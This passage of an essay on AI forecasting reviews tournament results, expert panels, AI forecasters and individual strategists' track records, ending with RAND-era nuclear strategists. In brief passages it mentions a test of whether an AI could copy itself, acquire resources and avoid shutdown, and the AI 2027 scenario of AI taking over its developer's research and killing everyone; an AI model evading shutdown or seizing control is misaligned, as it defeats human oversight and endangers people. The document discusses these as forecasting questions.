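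The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, but there this made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts' better forecasts on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast technical change.

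Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

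But individual participants didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. As in the 25-year study, combining forecasts helped a lot. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

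The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Performance on such questions is weak evidence of who would notice that a trend was about to break, which someone forecasting the Singularity would need to do.

### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to use the result. An alternative is to adopt the long-run risk estimates of the people who have been most accurate on questions that have answers. The institute tested whether this would favour either side by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. It found correlations close to zero.

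An outsider could trust the superforecasters because of their earlier success, or the experts because of their record on the AI questions. The most accurate participants were about as divided as everyone else over how worried to be about AI, so an outsider who deferred to them would still have had to choose between very different estimates.

The result does not prove that short-range forecasting skill is useless for judging long-run risk. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on the scores, which makes real correlations harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between skill and concern about AI is 0.3, and luck accounts for four-fifths of the variation in scores. The observed correlation would then be about 0.3 × √0.2, or 0.13, which is hard to tell from zero in a group of this size. The scores also covered several subjects, so someone with unusually good judgement about AI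 could have scored lower because of a question on the price of hydrogen.

Short-range results may be more useful for judging when advanced AI will arrive than whether it will cause extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on AI tests. But the most and least worried participants in the 2022 tournament largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the outcomes will do little to show which group is right about extinction.

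The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists, and the experts gave 9 percent.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and only one subject, AI risk. It published a report in 2024, and a version of it appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the report.

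There were 22 participants, 11 on each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

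At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.1 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 percent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. Many of those who changed their forecasts said that the project's arguments were not the reason.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed possible explanations for the disagreement in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thought the two sides had understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well, and he saw no sign that a thousand hours of discussion would have brought agreement.

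The participants may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. They therefore looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the long-run risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to about 1 percent, but they gave it only about a 1 percent chance of happening.

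This question was unlikely to bring the two sides together. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. If a sceptic now at 0.1 percent sees a 1 percent chance of moving up to 1 percent, their estimate after the other answer must be (0.1 − 0.01 × 1)/0.99, or about 0.09 percent. The sceptics therefore expected, with 99 percent probability, to move only from 0.10 to 0.09 percent. For a typical pair of opponents, one of the best cruxes would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between them.

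The two sides also cared about different evidence. The questions that would most have changed the concerned group's views were mostly about whether researchers could make AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to see evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI actually seeking power in harmful ways. News about AI's effect on the economy would not have changed either side's views much.

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. Very bad outcomes included large falls in population or human wellbeing as well as extinction. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045,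 while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450.

This reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to long theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

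One reader of the results argued that if a long argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. Another thought the concerned group had little choice, because anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory. I think the first reader has a point, but superforecasters' records come mostly from questions on which assuming slow change works well. Their scepticism would be more persuasive if AI had not surprised them so much in the 2022 tournament.

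Scholars in other fields have also found it hard to change each other's minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants in adversarial collaborations reported some change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

A pilot survey by METR and the institute found a similar pattern with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times faster before 2029. The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent, so this one piece of evidence would remove most of the disagreement. But the groups remained far apart on whether faster progress would lead to extreme events, such as world energy use doubling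 or halving in a year. The survey was tiny, but it suggests that evidence about AI's abilities does little to settle how AI will affect society.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began surveying a much larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

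On the first three surveys, the experts and superforecasters largely agreed, though the experts tended to expect slightly more progress. Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave similar answers. Disagreement between individuals still accounted for about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

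Critics objected to one question, which described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and people who expected less had no lower option. A co-author of the report replied that respondents only had to pick the scenario that matched best, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

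The critics also found a mistake in how the institute reported the answers. The institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average expert said 23 percent for rapid progress. The institute reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. And someone who thinks rapid progress has a 51 percent chance and would be obvious to everyone has no clear way to say so. The institute corrected the wording.

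AI progress soon outpaced some of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 5 of the 15 problems, or 33 percent, soon after the survey closed. The exact score means little with so few problems, but the median expert had not expected it for another five years.

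In the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average answers of people who took both surveys.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
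| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Over nine months, the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts on this question and closed half of the gap between them, without either group having to persuade the other. But most individuals moved very little, and nobody can say how much of the change came from new AI systems. The superforecasters' median date for human-level AI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

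The panel also shows how much an "expert view" depends on which experts are asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the ninth survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12 percent for the same definition of a catastrophe, without assuming rapid progress. AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, so the lower figures probably reflect the change of experts more than any evidence that the risk had fallen.

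### A Millennium Prize problem and METR's time horizons

In 2025 the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous mathematical problems in 2000, and only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30 percent or less and another quarter said 81 percent or more.

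In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the problem as an example of an advance whose date nobody could predict.

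The 60 percent forecast for 2040 looks good, with a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), but the forecasts for 2030 and 2027 score 0.64 and 0.81. The experts were right that AI would probably do this by 2040, but they thought it was most likely to happen in the 2030s. A single result is only weak evidence against them. Forecasters on the website Metaculus considered a related question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), and in about November 2025 they put the chance at 38 percent.

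The other forecasts concern METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI can complete with a given rate of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the eighth survey, the panel predicted the longest horizon that any AI would reach at 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

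In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. That figure is for 50 percent success on a new, harder set of tasks, so we can't compare it directly with the forecasts. But METR also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80 percent horizon grew at that rate from its level in May, it would have reached about 11 hours by late November. This rough estimate is three times what the panel expected for the end of the year, and more than the eight hours that the median expert expected by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028.

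These misses, like those in the 2022 tournament, were underestimates of AI progress. People who expected faster progress than the typical expert or superforecaster deserve credit for judging its speed, whether or not they had studied strategy for years.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts, and outsiders may soon be able to consult one instead of deferring to a person. The institute compares AI and human forecasts using a test called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from prediction websites, and the rest are generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

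In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction websites. But the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It planned to collect new answers in the autumn of 2026.

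Results from Metaculus have been less favourable to AI. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best appeared to beat the crowd but were well behind a group of expert forecasters. Metaculus also held four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, matching a team of its best forecasters against a team of the best AI systems. The human team won all four, though its second win could have been chance. In May 2026, Metaculus's best forecasters still ranked ahead of every individual AI system, and a simple extrapolation of the trend suggested that AI would catch up around June 2027.

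The results conflict less than they seem to. ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions, and many depend on looking up data and calculating base rates, which computers do well. Metaculus writes its questions by hand, and some have numeric answers. In its contests, the AI systems also had to beat a team of excellent forecasters, which is harder than matching a median superforecaster.

AI systems can practise on thousands of questions that resolve within weeks or months, so they get far more feedback than any strategist, but nobody has shown that they can forecast 25 years ahead.

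## The track records of individual AI strategists

People who defer on AI strategy usually defer to a particular person, and a few strategists have been publishing predictions long enough for others to check them against events. None of these records is a random sample, because people tend to look into a record that already seems unusually good or bad. It therefore matters who chose the predictions and whether they knew the outcomes when they chose. The subject of the predictions matters too, because some claims about technology, such as when an AI will win a medal in a mathematics contest, have already come true or failed, while claims about which actions help are mostly still open.

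### Five plans in 23 years

Eliezer Yudkowsky was about 20 when he published his first full strategy. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, so AI had to come first. He described these dates as deadlines, not as the most likely dates.

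Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan called for a whole AI industry because he thought no single project with realistic funding could build a mind. After founding the Singularity Institute in 2000, he added a note saying that a private research team might do it with fewer resources. His first view has held up better. He also wanted AI to earn money first as a tool for programmers. Coding has since become one of its main commercial uses, though he expected people to design these systems by hand, and they are instead trained on data. An admirer could present these predictions as remarkable hits, but the same document also contains the 2005 date.

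The institute, later MIRI, changed its plan several times.

| From about | Main plan | Why MIRI changed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | Build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible | It stopped assuming that greater intelligence brings better morals |
| 2003 | Work out how to make AI Friendly, then build one | Mathematical research seemed the best use of its money |
| 2013 | Do the mathematics, and build an AI only if necessary | An AI for one limited task looked easier to make safe |
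| 2015 to 2017 | Help a careful project build an AI that could stop others from building a dangerous one | Its newer research had "largely failed" by 2020 |
| 2023 | Persuade governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI | |

MIRI announced most of these changes when it made them, so nobody selected them with hindsight. The explanation for the first change comes from an account MIRI wrote in 2024.

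MIRI deserves some credit for changing its mind in public, which many organisations avoid. But someone who deferred to it throughout would have given money to speed up AI development in 2000 and lobbied governments to stop it in 2023. MIRI learned from arguments and failed research, as strategists can, but it took years each time. Anyone who defers to its fifth plan should allow for a fair chance that MIRI will drop that one too.

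### Garfinkel's list

In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". The essay frightened many readers. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than to other intelligent people who had thought about it for a long time. He supported this with six examples of what he saw as Yudkowsky's overconfidence.

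Two of Yudkowsky's predictions failed. In 1999 he guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The third comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement having a deep insight and using little computing power to build an AI that could rapidly improve itself. Hanson thought that computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more, and AI has since needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. But Hanson also praised Cyc, an attempt to give computers common sense by writing down facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

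Garfinkel also objected that Yudkowsky had treated some arguments for AI risk as much stronger than they were. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of disaster at around 50 percent in the early 2010s, when Garfinkel thinks the arguments still had large gaps. Finally, Garfinkel said that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel called the examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He had not fully read some of the works he criticised, and thought there was about an even chance that he would later want to correct something. On LessWrong, one reader asked why anyone would publish a list they knew to be misleading. Garfinkel defended the post by saying that Yudkowsky already enjoyed great respect and often drew attention to his own successes. He later said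 he had used the examples that came to mind first, and conceded that the post hadn't really shown how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserve.

At least one of Garfinkel's examples is also harsher than the record supports. He wrote that Yudkowsky had suggested economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 billion billion) in little more than a week. But in the passage, which Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky said that this "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology, and allowed some years for the earlier stages.

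The list shows that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong about how fast technology would advance. However, the two clear failures date from 2001 or earlier, and on his website he disowns everything he wrote up to then. Garfinkel thinks they still count, because founding an organisation to prevent a predicted catastrophe is more serious than writing a bad school essay, and because the old prediction closely resembles the current one. That is reasonable, but readers can't judge how often Yudkowsky is right from a list that leaves out his successful predictions.

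Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for people who open up a new subject, and that researchers with cleaner records had mostly avoided big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should correct for this and still give his general outlook a lot of weight, since the main benefit of deferring is learning which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker is a separate matter from giving reliable probabilities.

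Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, pointed out that the probabilities matter to anyone deciding how to spend money. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic protects humanity's future in only one case in 10,000, compared with more than half of cases if the risk from AI is below 50 percent. Shah had only heard the 99.99 percent figure second-hand, and another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was nearer 95 percent, in which case preventing the pandemic would protect humanity's future in one case in 20.

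Ngo used an example to show that deference need not have such drastic effects. Suppose a project is worthwhile only if a few of Yudkowsky's main claims are true, and he gives them a 90 percent chance while you give them 10 percent. You could halve his figure to correct for overconfidence, then give it 30 percent of the weight in your own estimate. That gives 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20 percent, which roughly doubles the project's apparent value. This is a sensible way to defer partially, but the result depends on the correction, and Yudkowsky's published record is too limited to show whether to halve his probabilities or divide them by ten.

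### Credit for early warnings

Ngo thought the effective altruism movement's strong shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade outweighed Garfinkel's whole list. Holden Karnofsky, who had criticized the institute in 2012, came to take the danger seriously and wrote an analysis of why he had dismissed it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Somebody who had listened to Yudkowsky in 2005 would have been thinking about this risk long before most AI researchers.

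This is good evidence that he could identify an important subject early. It is weaker evidence that he is right about how dangerous AI is, because it shows that people changed their minds, not that a prediction came true. Many of the people who now worry about AI also learned the arguments from Yudkowsky or Nick Bostrom, so their agreement isn't independent. Garfinkel made a similar point about the theory that covid escaped from a laboratory. The first person to take it seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have been first because they were too easily convinced.

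Yudkowsky thinks his early judgement of how important AI would be has held up well, and he has credited a few other people with bold predictions that came true. He says that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind foresaw that deep learning (training large neural networks on data) would work at all, and that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, foresaw that making the networks bigger would produce something like GPT-3. Both were building the systems they made predictions about and could learn from each system.

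### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have disagreed for years about how AI will transform the world. Christiano expects large effects on the economy to build up over several years, while Yudkowsky expects much less warning. In 2021 they looked for a near-term event to which they would assign different probabilities, and had trouble finding one. They settled on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for school students, between 2022 and 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability as 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as at least 16 percent, which he later treated as exactly 16.

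In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that a Google model got the same score and also missed only the sixth problem. Both scores were enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true.

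Yudkowsky had given an AI win a probability of 16% and Christiano had given it 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won, the result would have favoured Christiano by 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to one. Christiano had worked out both ratios in advance. A reader objected at the time that doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be far too much, because neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano largely agreed.

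Neither forecast was good. Christiano's Brier score was 0.85 and Yudkowsky's was 0.71 (lower is better). One reader of Christiano's post guessed 30 percent, purely on intuition. Another had just bet against gold on a prediction market, lowering the market's probability from 58 to 40 percent. Even at 40 percent, the market would have scored 0.36, so an outsider would have done better by deferring to it than to either strategist. Yudkowsky did beat the typical expert in the 2022 tournament, who scored about the same as Christiano.

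Working on AI did not guarantee a better forecast. The OpenAI researcher who announced the gold medal had predicted in 2021 that AI would score only 30 percent on a mathematics test by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

The medal is weak evidence about the wider disagreement. Christiano had written beforehand that the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had been trying to make AI prove theorems, so he had no steady trend to extend, and a surprise there would not show that progress is sudden in areas where many companies compete. Still, he thought that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent, and of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent.

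Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder. The contest usually has two hard problems. With a more typical set, the same models might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have looked slightly better than Yudkowsky.

Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests, and set a rule for deciding which problem that was. Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but under the rule the hardest problem that year was problem 3, which it did not solve. So the event never happened, and Christiano's forecast scored very well. Yudkowsky did not give a probability for it.

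Most of the sharper disagreements between Yudkowsky and Christiano are about events still in the future. For instance, Yudkowsky thinks it much less likely than Christiano does that, before AI ends the world as we know it, the world economy will double in a four-year period.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo praised fixed and scored predictions in his 2019 study of the Good Judgment Project. He later worked at OpenAI and now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he published "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story about AI starting in 2022. In it he described training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic.

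Some of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was wrong. He expected AI to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's system Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide much of the internet into separate political territories by 2026, which has not happened to nearly that extent. The scenario was still unusually good, but that is why people remember it. Many others wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and few people went back to the stories that failed.

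Kokotajlo's second scenario is a fairer test, because he already had a reputation when it came out and readers immediately began comparing it with events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an American company whose AI takes over its coding and then its research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It has two endings, one in which people slow down and keep control, and one in which the race continues and AI kills everyone. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

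Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, graded the scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. The table combines some of their results with a later one from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

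| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly rate of revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Top AI company's yearly rate of revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

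They were grading their own predictions, so their choices of method are worth checking. They averaged over categories of prediction, which gave about 65 percent, when averaging over individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75 percent. The choice of which curve to use for coding tasks made more difference. The length of task that AI could complete had grown at 66 percent of the pace on the graph they first published, but that graph contained an error. Measured against a corrected curve, it had grown at 104 percent of the predicted pace.

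By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. Their largest error was in predicting public attention to AI. In the scenario, the Chinese government had also merged the country's AI projects by then, but they saw no sign of this.

Outside assessments broadly agree, though they are less independent than they look. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of recent years, but relies on its writers' own grading for the overall pace of progress. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) summarises the magazine's check, which found the scenario largely right about revenue, electricity use, spending on data centres, coding and hacking, but much weaker on the effects on society. Johannes Haus, a consultant who tracks 66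 testable claims from the scenario, until recently put progress at about 70 percent of what it projected.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have predicted technology much better than they have predicted how people and governments would respond. This fits the 25-year study's finding that expertise helped with predictions about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Critics who called the scenario science fiction when it came out were wrong to dismiss its technical predictions.

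Kokotajlo's own forecasts have since changed a great deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

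Less than three months earlier, their own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. METR's estimate is uncertain, and the true acceleration could be as low as 1.3 times, so the miss may be smaller than it looks. But if the estimate is right, the 2025 story was more accurate on this point than the more careful model that the same people built later. Someone who deferred to Kokotajlo's median would have planned for quite different dates in January and in November of the same year.

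### Legg's date and older timelines

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has kept much the same date for human-level AI for over fifteen years. In 2011 he gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. In November 2026, as Digg reported, he provisionally gave a 65 percent chance that "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would arrive before 2028. By this he means roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks that people typically can.

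If such an AI does arrive on time, Legg's forecast would deserve some praise, because most AI researchers expected to wait much longer. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Many people will call Legg's forecast one of the greats, but a forecast of 50 percent scores the same whether or not the event happens. They will also already know which date was right when they pick Legg out from the many others who named one.

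Such dates were common. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 collection contained 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made over several decades, and more than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years away. Legg's date was 17 years away in 2011, so an ordinary forecaster writing that year could easily have chosen it. More unusually, Legg kept his date as it came closer, while many such predictions move later each year.

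The collection can't show whether expertise improved such predictions, because Armstrong and Sotala had misidentified the experts in their data. Most of the predicted dates also hadn't arrived yet. The earliest dates, from researchers in the 1950s and 1960s who expected human-level AI within a generation, had passed without it.

### Whether the plans were any good

A strategist can be right about technology and still give poor advice. Ngo imagined a forecaster who correctly sees that computing power will drive AI progress but believes that individuals can't change the future. The forecasts would be useful, but there would be little reason to follow this person's plans. Ngo would rather judge strategists by how well their past recommendations would have worked, but Shah thought this extremely hard.

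In 2025, Wei Dai reopened an old argument with Yudkowsky about whether MIRI had been right, around 2013, to aim at building a Friendly AI that would change the world. Wei Dai argued that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time, though MIRI's defenders can say that nobody knew then how hard the problem was, so it was worth trying in case it was easy. In Wei Dai's view, a small team working quickly and in secret could overlook dangers, and would have to answer deep ethical questions by itself. Its members could also end up with enormous power over everybody else. Wei Dai also thought the plan had made it harder for people who wanted to slow AI down to get attention. One participant asked for examples, but the discussion didn't settle the point.

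Wei Dai chose this case partly to show that he had been right, so it is not a fair sample of his judgement. But he did argue against the plan as early as 2004, suggesting that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring ways to enhance human intelligence. In 2023 MIRI made publicity and policy its priorities, which is close to the first half of his advice.

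One defender replied that most of Wei Dai's objections applied to any project that might build superintelligence. He argued that somebody was going to build it, and that a large official project would be just as likely to miss hidden dangers. A second said that a team could try to solve the problem and not switch anything on if it failed. This is roughly what happened, since MIRI never built an AI. Wei Dai answered that a closed team might wrongly believe it had succeeded, as cryptographers sometimes do even when everyone can check their proofs. He thought it was lucky that MIRI's ideas had fallen so far short of working.

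Wei Dai is more convincing here. The second defence works only if the team can tell success from failure, and Wei Dai objected that it might not be able to. Still, MIRI never faced that decision, so nobody knows what it would have done.

Wei Dai's own alternative was to raise more children of exceptional ability and try to delay AI. The enhancement plan looks less practical now than it did in 2011. If people had started then, the first of these children would become researchers in about 2036. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, that would be nine years too late unless someone had also managed to delay AI. The defender who had called the risks unavoidable also doubted that enhancement would have helped, because today's most gifted people have done more to advance dangerous AI than to make it safe.

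Yudkowsky's early warnings helped create the field of AI safety, but they may also have helped start DeepMind, one of the companies racing to build AGI. Legg, one of its founders, first heard about AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Wei Dai's critics distinguished these effects from those of MIRI's plan to build an AI itself, which they thought had done little to speed up the race. Ngo and Shah both judged Yudkowsky's overall influence probably good, mainly because people began safety research earlier than they otherwise would have, though neither could know what would have happened without his warnings.

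Lifland and colleagues now want the whole industry to pause or greatly slow development of the most advanced AI, and governments to then reach an international agreement. Their forecast for 2027 will soon prove right or wrong if companies carry on as they are. If companies pause and no disaster follows, that alone won't show whether the pause prevented one or none was coming.

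## Nuclear strategists, who also worked without outcomes

No two nuclear-armed countries have fought a nuclear war, so nobody knows from experience how to win, limit or prevent one. In the 1950s and 1960s the American government still had to decide how many nuclear weapons to build, where to keep them and when to threaten to use them. It took much of its advice from civilians, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the Air Force. Like Singularity strategists, they spent years thinking about an event that had not happened. Archives have since opened, so we can check some of their beliefs and those of the leaders they advised.

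### Economists among the generals

Herman Kahn, a physicist who joined RAND in 1947, argued in 1965 that nuclear war was too far from anyone's experience for historical analogies to help much, so people had to rely on abstract analysis. Wilson (2013) quotes this argument in *Military Wisdom and Nuclear Weapons* and rejects it. If Kahn was right, a general's years of combat counted for much less than they had before 1945, and an economist or mathematician could compete with him on strategy.

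Civilian strategists gained real power in 1961, when Robert McNamara became President Kennedy's defence secretary and hired many of them from RAND (Li, 2016). One of them, William Kaufmann, served under seven defence secretaries and drafted many of their speeches. Another, Alain Enthoven, was an economist of about 30 who had spent four years at RAND. Opponents called these advisers the "Whiz Kids".

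According to a much-repeated secondhand story, Enthoven once told a general that they had both fought the same number of nuclear wars. Kahn's biographer, quoted in The American Conservative, tells a very similar story in which Kahn asked officers who doubted his competence, "How many thermonuclear wars have you fought recently?" Perhaps both men said it, or perhaps people retelling the story attributed one man's line to the other.

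It is a good answer to a general who claims authority from experience, but Enthoven had fought no nuclear wars either. His reason for expecting people to listen to him was that he and his colleagues could analyse parts of the problem better than the officers had.

### Where to keep the bombers

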